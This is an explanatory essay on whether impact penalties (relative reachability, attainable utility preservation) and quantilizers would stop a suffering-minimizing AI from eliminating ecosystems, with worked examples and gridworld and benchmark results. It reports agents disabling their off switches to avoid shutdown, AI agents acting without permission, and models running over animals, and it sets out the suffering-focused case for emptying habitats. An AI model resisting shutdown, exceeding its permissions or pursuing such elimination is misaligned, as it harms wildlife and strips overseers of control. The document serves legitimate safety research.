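# Would impact penalties and mild optimization stop an AI from eliminating ecosystems?

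## Why an AI might eliminate an ecosystem, and what an impact penalty is

Impact penalties and mild optimization are two families of proposals from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Both address the worry that a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal may do something drastic to achieve it. An impact penalty, which some papers call an impact regularizer, lowers the AI's reward according to how much the AI has changed the world. Mild optimization covers any design in which the AI does not search as hard as it can for the highest-scoring action.

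Wild animal suffering is a hard case for both impact penalties and mild optimization. Suppose someone builds a suffering-minimizing AI, one whose objective rewards it for reducing the total suffering of sentient beings (beings that can have good or bad experiences). It might vaccinate wild animals against a disease or get rid of a parasite. It might also find that the surest way to reduce suffering is ecosystem elimination, which means removing all or nearly all of an ecosystem's animal life by any method. The people who wrote the objective probably wanted interventions like the vaccines and would be appalled by the elimination.

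### How less suffering can come to mean no animals

The argument for elimination starts from how animals reproduce. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, quotes figures from the writer Fred Hapgood. A lioness might bear 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more. If a population stays about the same size, only one offspring per parent lives to take the parent's place. The others die, and in most species death rates are highest among the young. By an estimate that Katz cites, wild mammals, birds and teleost fishes (the group to which most living fish belong) outnumber humans by more than a thousand to one. That estimate leaves out insects, for which a large group of experts declared in 2024 that there is "a realistic possibility" of conscious experience.

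Some authors conclude that nature contains more suffering than happiness. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, calls this plausible because many wild animals have tens or hundreds of offspring at a time and most of these die young, often painfully. According to an essay on his Reducing Suffering website, if small, short-lived animals account for most of the suffering, then reducing it will often mean having fewer of them. The essay concludes that more habitat destruction is better in most cases, and it counts parking lots and buildings among the "safe bets" because they keep plants from growing on a piece of land for decades.

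Tomasik does not recommend campaigning for this. Habitat loss could contribute to wars over scarce resources, which might cause more suffering later, and most people like ecosystems and would turn against a movement that wanted to destroy them. He would rather argue against spreading wildlife to other planets. These reasons are mostly strategic, so they would matter much less to an AI capable of acting without allies than to an advocate who needs them.

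Philosophers discuss a more general form of this argument, which Knutsson (2019) traces to Ingemar Hedenius in 1955 and R. N. Smart in 1958. They usually direct it against negative utilitarianism, the theory that the only duty is to minimize suffering. The theory implies that it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth, if someone could, because nobody would be left to suffer. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, faces arguments at least as bad. It too would approve of killing everyone if the future held more suffering than happiness, or if happier beings could take their place. So objectives that count happiness can also be dangerous.

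People disagree about whether most wild animals' lives are bad on balance. Katz reports several doubts that Heather Browning and Walter Veit raised in 2023: most deaths are short compared with the life before them, shock may numb the pain of the most violent ones, and ordinary moments of eating or exploring may feel good. Katz thinks these doubts strongly support agnosticism but only weakly support optimism. Nobody knows how intense the good and bad experiences are, and being brief or partly numbed does little to make a violent death acceptable. All three agree that there is a great deal of suffering in nature.

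The importance of this dispute depends on what the AI's objective counts. If Browning and Veit are right, an AI that weighs happiness against suffering would have reason to keep an ecosystem. An AI that counts only suffering would still lack one, because each sentient animal adds some suffering to the total, or at best none, and happiness never reduces it. An empty ecosystem therefore gets the best possible score, even compared with one where nearly every life goes well. This follows from the definition of the objective, however good or bad nature is. Elimination could still score worse than leaving the ecosystem alone if it caused enough suffering, either to the animals during the killing or to others afterwards.

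### The agent and its reward

Papers on impact penalties mostly use the model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to behave from a numerical reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, and the AI, which these papers call the agent, picks an available action. The world then moves to a new state, possibly with some chance involved, and the agent receives its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also assume that the agent always has a do-nothing action, with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This assumption gives a meaning to the phrase "what would have happened without the AI", which many penalties depend on.

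The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but later rewards count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how quickly their weight falls. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its full value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81 percent.

The discount factor matters a lot for a suffering-minimizing AI. In an invented example, an ecosystem produces one unit of suffering per step for as long as it exists, while eliminating it would cause 50 units at once and none afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ongoing suffering has a discounted total of 100 units (1 divided by 1 − 0.99), so elimination halves the total. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted total is only 10 units, and the same AI would leave the ecosystem alone. The more weight the AI gives to the distant future, the more immediate harm it will accept to prevent later suffering.

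### Subtracting a penalty

Writing "and do not destroy the forest" into the reward might work for that one known danger, but a designer would have to think of every such danger beforehand. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat the rest of the world. The second part is much easier to get wrong, because it has to cover everything that might happen outside the task. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. Instead of listing what matters, the designer discourages large changes in general.

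Krakovna and colleagues write the result as a subtraction, which the agent faces at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

A designer has three choices to make in this formula. The baseline is the state of the world that the actual state is compared with, such as the world when the AI was switched on, or the world as it would now be if the AI had never acted. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number, for example by counting how many states of the world can no longer be reached. The penalty weight, β (λ in some papers), sets how much that number counts against the reward. If β is zero, there is no penalty. If β is high enough and the baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing, the AI's best policy is to do nothing.

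*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes research on side effects as penalizing an agent for departing from a baseline, often one in which it takes no action. The proposals differ in their details, and Lindner and colleagues find unsolved problems with all three choices.

A penalty on change makes sense as a substitute for good behaviour only if the world is already in fairly good shape. Lindner and colleagues say the method assumes an environment that people have already arranged to suit themselves. That assumption is reasonable for a kitchen, but it fits a forest badly if the interests being considered are those of the mice.

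### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain why they prefer an impact penalty to a strict ban on irreversible changes. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Broken vases and broken eggs are equally irreversible, but the agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little more time. Breaking the vase is therefore a side effect, a change that is not part of the task, while breaking the eggs is an intended effect. A strict ban would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from ever making the omelette.

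A penalty can lead an agent to avoid breaking the vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the short path earns 10 points, the detour earns 9, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 3. The short path then nets only 7 points, so the agent takes the detour. If the omelette also earns 10 points and breaking the eggs also carries a penalty of 3, making the omelette nets 7 points and doing nothing nets none, so the agent breaks the eggs.

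This calculation doesn't take anyone's intentions into account. The agent spares the vase because it can easily go around it, but breaks the eggs because it can't get the reward any other way. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the size of the task reward to show which effects the designer intended.

So for a suffering-minimizing AI, is the loss of an ecosystem the vase or the omelette?

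The ecosystem may be like the vase if the AI has another way to reduce suffering. Contraception, vaccines and parasite control all do so without emptying a forest. If some mix of them could achieve nearly as much as elimination, even a modest penalty might be enough to make the AI choose it instead. The comparison also fits narrower tasks. If someone asks an AI to cure a disease in a deer herd and it poisons the whole valley to kill the carrier, the destruction of the valley is clearly a side effect.

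For an AI whose objective really is to minimize total suffering, killing the animals looks more like the means to its goal than an avoidable side effect, just as breaking eggs is how a cook makes an omelette. This is an uncomfortable conclusion. If most suffering comes from animals that are born in great numbers and die young, any working ecosystem will keep producing it. Vaccines would remove one cause of early death but leave the others, so no alternative would earn the AI nearly as much reward as eliminating the ecosystem.

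Impact penalties are designed to limit side effects, which makes them an awkward fit for a suffering-minimizing AI that eliminates ecosystems. Lindner and colleagues divide the reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the world, and the penalty makes up for gaps in the second part. Here the mistake is in the task itself. When a task requires some disruption, a large reward for it is decent evidence that somebody wants the result. The formula treats a large reward for eliminating an ecosystem the same way, even though that reward is evidence only that somebody wrote down the wrong objective. The penalty might still stop the AI, but it would have to be bigger than the reward, since there may be no less harmful way of doing the task to steer the AI towards.

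People could reasonably hold three views here. The most hopeful is that impact penalties do protect ecosystems, because wiping one out closes off so many possible futures that any sensible measure of impact would score it as enormous. The second is that the problem is optimizing too hard for the best score, and that a milder optimizer would fix it, because an AI that picks at random among the better options in a trusted range of actions would seldom pick anything as extreme as elimination. The third is that either restraint would block help as well as harm. On this view, a rule that stops an AI from transforming a forest for the worse would also stop a beneficial intervention, meaning a deliberate change to nature that leaves wild animals better off, if the change is large enough to matter.

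### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these methods on ecosystem elimination. The evidence consists of results from small simulated worlds and what we can infer from the methods' definitions.

Many of those worlds are gridworlds, boards of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published a set of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, including a test for side effects. The two standard learning agents they tried did not solve the set satisfactorily. Krakovna and colleagues compared their penalties on such boards, with a box to push or a vase on a conveyor belt. They call the boards simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept.

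The closest thing to an ecosystem in this literature is SafeLife, an environment based on Conway's Game of Life and introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one move can set off changes far away. The agent earns points for creating patterns of cells in marked places or for removing unwanted red ones. Fragile green patterns grow nearby, often tangled up with the targets, and a separate safety score measures how much the agent has disturbed them. Agents trained on points alone completed their tasks but caused large side effects. A very simple penalty helped only in limited scenarios. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. This method penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals.

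Wainwright and Eckersley require SafeLife's green patterns to be neutral to the agent's reward. The agent gains nothing from destroying them in themselves, so any damage is a side effect, like a robot knocking over a vase. The green cells therefore differ in an important way from wildlife facing a suffering-minimizing AI, which would be rewarded for removing what the penalty is there to protect. SafeLife, as they describe it, does not test this case.

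Moving from grids to real landscapes would add another difficulty, because nobody can observe the full state of a wetland. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that existing impact measures need an agent that can observe the state of the world, which is one reason they have stayed in relatively simple settings. Overman and Bayati (2026) did move beyond grids in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapting the idea behind attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. On coding problems and text adventure games, their method reduced harmful choices while keeping most of the agents' usefulness.

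Tests of this kind have only recently included animals. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models direct tractors harvesting corn in a simulated field. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used two units from a supply of about 200. The share of animals killed ranged from 0.4 percent for one model to 98.8 percent for another, and every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. When the briefing no longer listed moral conduct among the things that counted, all six models with a reasoning mode killed more than 84 percent. Like a vase in a robot's path, the animals were obstacles that the models could easily avoid. The experiment measured what the models chose to do with no impact penalty in place.

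## The case for penalties: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

If impact penalties work as their supporters hope, nobody has to tell an AI what an ecosystem is worth. The AI would be penalized for closing off possible futures, and the penalty for eliminating an ecosystem would be large. Economists made a similar case for leaving wild land alone more than forty years before AI researchers took up the idea, and the argument's assumptions are easier to see in their version.

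### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that in some important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental damage lowers the project's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. The harm from an irreversible loss exceeds its expected damage because the loss also removes the chance to decide differently once people know more. Economists call the value of that chance option value, or quasi-option value when distinguishing it from another concept related to risk aversion.

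Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner finds out how much the land would be worth in each condition. Someone who ignored this coming information would work out the average value of each use and pick the higher. Someone who waits can look first and then pick. The option value is the difference:

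option value = average of (the better use, picked after learning) − the better of (the two average values)

The value of keeping options open is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who is happy to gamble should count it.

The same arithmetic works for wild animals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the animals in a wetland have a 60 percent chance of bad lives, worth −100 over the long run, and a 40 percent chance of good ones, worth +100. An empty wetland is worth 0. Keeping the animals is worth −20 on average, so a planner who had to decide permanently now would empty the wetland. A planner who can wait for better research would keep the animals if their lives turn out to be good and empty the wetland if not. That plan is worth 40 on average, so the option value is 40. Emptying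 the wetland today makes sense only if more than 40 in value would be lost while waiting.

All of this comes from the fact that emptying the wetland loses the animals for good, while keeping it leaves the option of emptying it later.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that species and wild ecosystems fit the model unusually well. Their loss is irreversible and hard to compensate for. People also know very little about what they would be losing, since most endangered species live undiscovered in tropical forests. For example, a wild perennial relative of corn was found in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. If breeders could cross it with ordinary corn, American farmers might save about $4 billion a year on seed and ploughing, though Fisher and Krutilla call this estimate highly conjectural. They mostly consider benefits to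 humans, but the model applies to any benefit that people may discover later.

The argument has two limits. First, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, delay has no value if nobody will learn anything from it. Research would have to be able to tell us whether a frog's life is worth living, and it's not obvious that it can. Second, option value may be small. The same guide describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Option value can tip a close decision, but it won't necessarily stop a planner, or an AI, that sees an enormous gain in going ahead.

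### Keeping options open for a goal that nobody has stated yet

A suffering-minimizing AI lacks the planner's reason to wait. Happiness doesn't count in its objective, so no discovery about the animals' happiness could make keeping them the better choice. In the wetland example, the option value of waiting would be zero for this AI. But the people who wrote the objective might learn something that makes them regret the loss.

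Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a mathematical form to this situation. Their AI doesn't know its designers' true goal, only how likely various goals are. At some later moment the designers reveal the true one, and from then on the AI pursues it. They prove that before this moment the best policy strikes a balance between two things, the average reward over all the possible goals and the AI's ability to achieve whichever goal it ends up with. If the designers have the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step, the AI should act as if the reward for being in a state were

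(1 − p) × average reward of the state + p × average of the most the AI could achieve from there

with later rewards discounted a little more steeply than usual. The second term does the work of option value. An emptied wetland does well on it only for goals that an empty wetland satisfies, while an intact wetland leaves the AI able to serve those goals and the opposite ones.

This is a good reason for an AI to be careful, but it applies only if the designers expect to correct the AI and give some probability to goals for which the animals matter. If p is zero, the second term disappears. If every goal on the list is to minimize suffering, keeping the animals serves none of them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also warn that an AI that simply builds up its ability to pursue goals may use that ability to prevent people from correcting it.

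Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are older than this proof, and neither needs a list of goals the designers might really have. The first counts states of the world, and the second can use randomly generated goals.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of one state from another, meaning how easily the agent could get there if it did nothing but try. In symbols:

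R(x; y) = the highest average value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Krakovna and colleagues also consider undiscounted reachability, in which γ is 1 and R is the probability that the agent can ever get from x to y, however many steps it takes.

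The obvious way to turn this into a penalty is the unreachability measure:

d(actual; baseline) = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

The unreachability penalty is 0 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if the agent can never get back to it. Its flaw is that it can't exceed 1. An agent that has broken one vase has already made the baseline unreachable, so breaking 99 more adds no penalty. Likewise, an AI that had wiped out a single species of beetle could clear the rest of the forest without increasing its penalty.

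Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all the states of the world instead of only the baseline. For each state, it compares how reachable that state is from the baseline with how reachable it is from where things actually stand. Losses count and gains are ignored. The penalty is the average loss over all n states:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/n) × sum over every state s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

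A simple example is a wetland that can be intact, free of a parasite that makes its animals ill, or empty of animals. The wetland is invented, but the numbers follow from the definitions. Suppose the wetland would stay intact if the AI did nothing, the AI can remove the parasite or empty the wetland at any time, and nobody can restock an empty wetland. With undiscounted reachability, the penalties are as follows.

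| What the AI does | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all three | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the parasite, but could put it back | all three | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the parasite for good | parasite removed, emptied | 1 | 1/3 |
| Empties the wetland | emptied | 1 | 2/3 |

The unreachability measure gives the same penalty to permanently curing the animals and to killing them all. Relative reachability penalizes killing them all twice as much as permanently curing them, and gives no penalty to a reversible cure. Discounting changes these results only slightly. If γ is 0.9 and each change takes one step, the penalty is about 0.03 for the reversible cure and about 0.63 for killing all the animals.

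Nothing in the formula says that animals matter. Emptying the wetland is expensive because a wetland with animals in it can become an empty one, while an empty one can't become anything else. A more detailed description of the wetland would strengthen this effect. It might include thousands of states with different mixtures of animals but still only one with none, and then emptying the wetland would cost very nearly the maximum of 1. (The extra detail would change the price of removing the parasite as well, so a lot depends on how the designer describes the world.)

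The penalty could then steer the AI towards a gentler way of reducing suffering. Suppose that emptying the wetland earns 15 points, that a reversible treatment for the parasite earns 9, and that the penalty weight β is 30. Emptying the wetland nets −5 points and the treatment nets 9, so the AI treats the animals. With a β of 6, emptying the wetland would net 11 points, so the AI would kill the animals. Finding the right weight is a separate, hard problem.

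The formula also treats all states as equally important, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. That might improve the penalty, but people would still have to tell the AI what an ecosystem is worth.

### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures on a board from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. The agent can also take a slightly longer route, pushing the box to the right, where it can still be pushed back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move.

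Even on the safe route, the agent can't return exactly to its starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes and gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, and those states are a large share of the total.

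The results matched these expectations. On a scale where 1 means the safe route and 0 means the corner, an agent without a penalty scored 0. So did every agent with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline it used. Agents with relative reachability came close to 1, and so did agents with a measure based on attainable utility preservation. (The other boards in the paper, with sushi and a vase on conveyor belts, mainly test the choice of baseline.)

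Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept whichever worked best, judged by a hidden score of how the agent ought to behave. None of these values made the unreachability measure work, which is fairly strong evidence against it. The same tuning weakens the evidence in favour of relative reachability, because a designer who had such a score for an ecosystem could simply use it as the objective.

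### Attainable utility preservation

In its exact form, relative reachability compares every state with every other one. This is manageable on a small board and hopeless in anything like a real landscape. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the full set of states with a limited number of goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary rewards, which it never tries to earn. They serve only to measure impact. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(action), the most it could expect to earn over time if it took the action now and pursued nothing but that reward afterwards. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing:

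penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term, the total that the agent could expect after doing nothing:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty / (sum over all i of Qᵢ(doing nothing))

If an action left the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward, the fraction would equal 1 and the agent would lose β points.

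The wetland example can be worked through with three auxiliary rewards. The first gives a point for every step at which there are frogs, the second for every step at which the parasite is there to study, and the third for every step at which the wetland is empty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point per step adds up to 10 if the points start now and to 9 if they start one step later. After doing nothing, the agent could therefore earn 10, 10 or 9, which add up to a scaling term of 29. After emptying the wetland, it could earn 0, 0 or 10. The changes are 10, 10 and 1, so the scaled penalty is 21/29, or about 0.72. Removing the parasite for good changes only the second reward, from 10 to 0, which gives a scaled penalty of 10/29, or about 0.34.

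These figures are close to the 2/3 and 1/3 for relative reachability, and the two methods are closely related. If AUP has one auxiliary reward for each state of the world and counts only losses, it becomes very similar to relative reachability.

AUP normally counts gains as well as losses. In the example, emptying the wetland made the third reward easier to earn, and that one-point gain added as much to the penalty as a one-point loss would have. Turner and colleagues explain why the penalty includes gains, even in things people want, with the case of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. A switched-off agent can't earn any reward, so avoiding the shutdown, say by hiding in the factory, would increase what it could earn. A penalty on all change discourages hiding, while a penalty on losses alone would not. It equally discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody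 has asked it to.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same thing on a board where the agent can disable its own off switch. With a baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. They add that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes.

Penalizing gains may matter even more for ecosystems than for off switches. An AI with only the powers of an office assistant couldn't eliminate the animal life of a river basin. It would first need machinery, poisons or engineered organisms, and probably money and legal authority as well. Each of these would make it better at pursuing many goals that have nothing to do with wildlife, so AUP would penalize the AI before it had harmed any animals. This is an inference from the definition, but it is one of the better reasons to think that AUP might prevent elimination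 on a large scale. A small pond would get much less protection, because an AI could poison it without acquiring much.

### Why random goals might be enough

Designers who choose the auxiliary rewards may not have to list everything they want to protect, such as frogs. Turner and colleagues argue that goals are connected. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs what the machine makes. An action that damages the goal the designers had in mind will probably damage many others too. An agent that stays able to pursue an arbitrary collection of goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one isn't in the collection.

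"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" generates auxiliary rewards by giving every state of the world a random number between 0 and 1. In a wetland, such a reward would attach some value to every possible mixture of animals, even if its designers never mentioned animals. Most of those values would be out of reach once the animals were gone.

The argument does rely on the AI itself having some use for the wetland in pursuing those goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, which can be quite different from an animal's.

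### Five small boards

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them, and for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt in the fifth. In each gridworld, the agent could also misbehave in one way, which counted as −2 in a score it never saw. The standard settings used 30 random auxiliary rewards, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps.

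| Board | Misbehaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good | misbehaved | avoided it | avoided it |
| Damage | bumping into a person who is walking up and down | misbehaved | avoided it | avoided it |
| Correction | disabling the off switch | misbehaved | misbehaved | avoided it |
| Offset | saving the vase, then putting it back on the belt | avoided it | misbehaved | avoided it |
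| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided it | avoided it | avoided it |

AUP was the only method that got the best result on all five boards. The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains too. Their experiments mostly showed the benefit of design choices that could be built into either method.

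The Damage board is the closest to the question of wildlife. A person paces up and down the board, and the agent removes them if it bumps into them. The agent gets no reward from the person, and none of the random rewards was written to protect people. The agent still went around the person, presumably because their disappearance would have made many states of the board unreachable.

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that "merely *five* sufficed" to prevent the side effect. If the random goals were unrelated, they should have needed an enormous number before one resembled a ban on side effects. The result is evidence that goals are related, at least on boards with a few dozen states, where everything is close to everything else. But in the real world, a swamp on another continent may have very little to do with anything the AI could be asked to do.

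The AUP agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its board and planned nine steps ahead. A second version, which had no model and learned by trial and error, disabled the off switch. It compared acting with not acting over a single step, and the shutdown was still at least a step away when it made its choice, so disabling the switch seemed to change very little. Ecological damage is often delayed too. If an AI blocks the stream that feeds a marsh, the marsh may look much the same the next day, and a penalty that compares only the next moment would hardly register the loss.

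### Living patterns

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which Turner wrote with Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli in 2020, extended AUP from boards with dozens of states to the billions of states in SafeLife, the environment based on the Game of Life. It tested whether agents could complete their tasks without destroying the green patterns nearby.

In three of the four tasks, the agent had to build patterns. One board was easy, one had more green cells in the way, and one had "spawners" that kept producing new yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent had to remove red cells. The experimenters measured damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the board had developed on its own. An agent that left all the green cells alone scored 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

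The boards were too large to assign a random number to every state. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number, which had no particular meaning, became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to earn it, then trained on the real task with the penalty applied. The table compares the results with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

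| Task | Damage to green cells | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy board | 28% of the damage without a penalty | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while spawners add new cells | 39% | 111% of the reward without a penalty |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The board with spawners most resembles an ecosystem, because it keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. AUP cut the damage there by more than half and also raised the reward. A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused less damage than AUP on two of the three boards without spawners. On the board with spawners, it made the agent wander erratically and usually get no reward. AUP's result there is encouraging for anyone who hopes to protect a real forest, where a penalty on every change would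 also be useless.

However, the agents with the penalty still did between a quarter and three quarters as much damage as unrestrained agents. That may be good enough for a robot that works near flower beds, but an ecosystem that suffers 39 percent of the damage it otherwise would have could still collapse. These tests also used the same boards the agents had trained on. When the agents trained on more boards, the damage tended to increase, although AUP always did better than no penalty. Raising the penalty weight made the agents more cautious until, beyond a certain point, they stopped moving at all.

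One auxiliary reward was enough, which fits the idea that goals are connected, since destroying patterns seems to make almost any goal harder. But four or eight worked worse than one, even though more goals ought to give a better picture of what the agent is ruling out. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had expected the opposite and couldn't fully explain the result. They also tried replacing the network's number with a random mixture of what the agent could see. This cut the damage by 48 percent among the spawners but made little difference elsewhere. So random goals offer some protection in a complicated world, but nobody can yet predict how much.

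### Work since 2025

Six years later, AI systems still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models changed or sent something without permission in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved what the user had asked for. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looked for harm in programming tasks selected for that purpose. The agents completed more than 95 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent both successfully and safely.

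Neither of these studies tested an impact penalty. Researchers who still work on penalties have mostly adapted them to their own purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the results of an action and compares them with the results of doing nothing at that step, as AUP does. It penalizes only negative effects, so the agent can make improvements without a penalty, but this removes AUP's protection against an AI that is gathering power.

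Overman and Bayati went further in adapting AUP to language models. They list three weaknesses of the original: the agent has to work out the best it could do on every auxiliary reward, the designer has no principled way to choose the penalty weight, and there is no guaranteed limit on how often the agent will still do harm. Their version replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjusts the weight over time. This makes the method usable on real tasks, but it gives up the most attractive part of the original idea, which was to avoid having to define harm. Overseers that watch for particular kinds of harm need such a definition. If none of them takes wild animals into account, their scores may hardly change when the animals disappear.

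*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its own system, which sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how well someone could undo them. The system can ask a human for approval before an agent does anything hard to reverse. It depends on people classifying the actions in advance, with help from AI, and they find this difficult. When Sufi rated 148 software tools with an AI assistant's suggestions, the ratings agreed with the existing draft for only 75.

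Their experiments with files also show why "reversible" can be misleading. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back exactly what was there before the agent changed it, but erased whatever a colleague had written since. An AI that killed the animals in a forest and later restocked it with the same species might likewise return to a state that its penalty counts as the original. An undiscounted reachability penalty would then be zero, even though the animals it had killed would still be dead.

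## The case for optimizing less: quantilizers and other mild optimizers

An impact penalty only changes an AI's score, and the AI still searches as hard as it can for the plan that scores highest. A capable AI may therefore find a plan whose harm the penalty doesn't measure, such as killing a forest's animals and restocking it later. Supporters of mild optimization think the search itself is the danger. Most plans that people would draw up for a river valley are fairly ordinary, such as fencing off a stream, vaccinating the badgers or leaving things alone. Killing every animal in the valley comes up mainly when something searches an enormous number of plans for the one that scores best.

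Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this intuition into a precise design called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. People would find this bizarre, so an AI that mostly acts as people do would be unlikely to try it. Emptying a wetland so that nothing in it can suffer is a similar strategy.

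### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted set of probabilities for the available actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The designer also picks a number q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then chooses an action in three steps.

1. It ranks the actions by their expected score.
2. It goes down the list from the top until the actions it has passed make up a share q of the base distribution's probability.
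3. It discards everything below that point and picks at random from the rest, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

If q is 0.1, the AI picks at random from the top 10 percent of what a human might do. If q is 1, it imitates the human. As q shrinks towards 0, the AI comes closer to picking the best-scoring action that a human could conceivably take.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits the harm. The actions that remain after step 2 had a total probability of q, and their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each of them grows by a factor of 1/q. (An action right on the border may grow by less.) No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before:

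quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ base probability of that action / q

Now suppose that each action does some amount of harm, which can be anything the score leaves out but is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all the actions gives the guarantee:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

With a q of 0.1, the AI does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the humans whose actions it draws on, and with a q of 0.01 at most 100 times. The bound covers harms the designers don't know about, such as the loss of a wetland's frogs when nobody involved knew the frogs were there.

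Taylor also proved that no other design can score higher while guaranteeing this bound on harm. Suppose an AI made one action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If all the harm came from that action, the AI would break the bound. To guarantee the bound for every possible kind of harm, an AI must therefore apply the 1/q cap to every action. It scores highest under that cap by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, starting from the top, as a quantilizer does.

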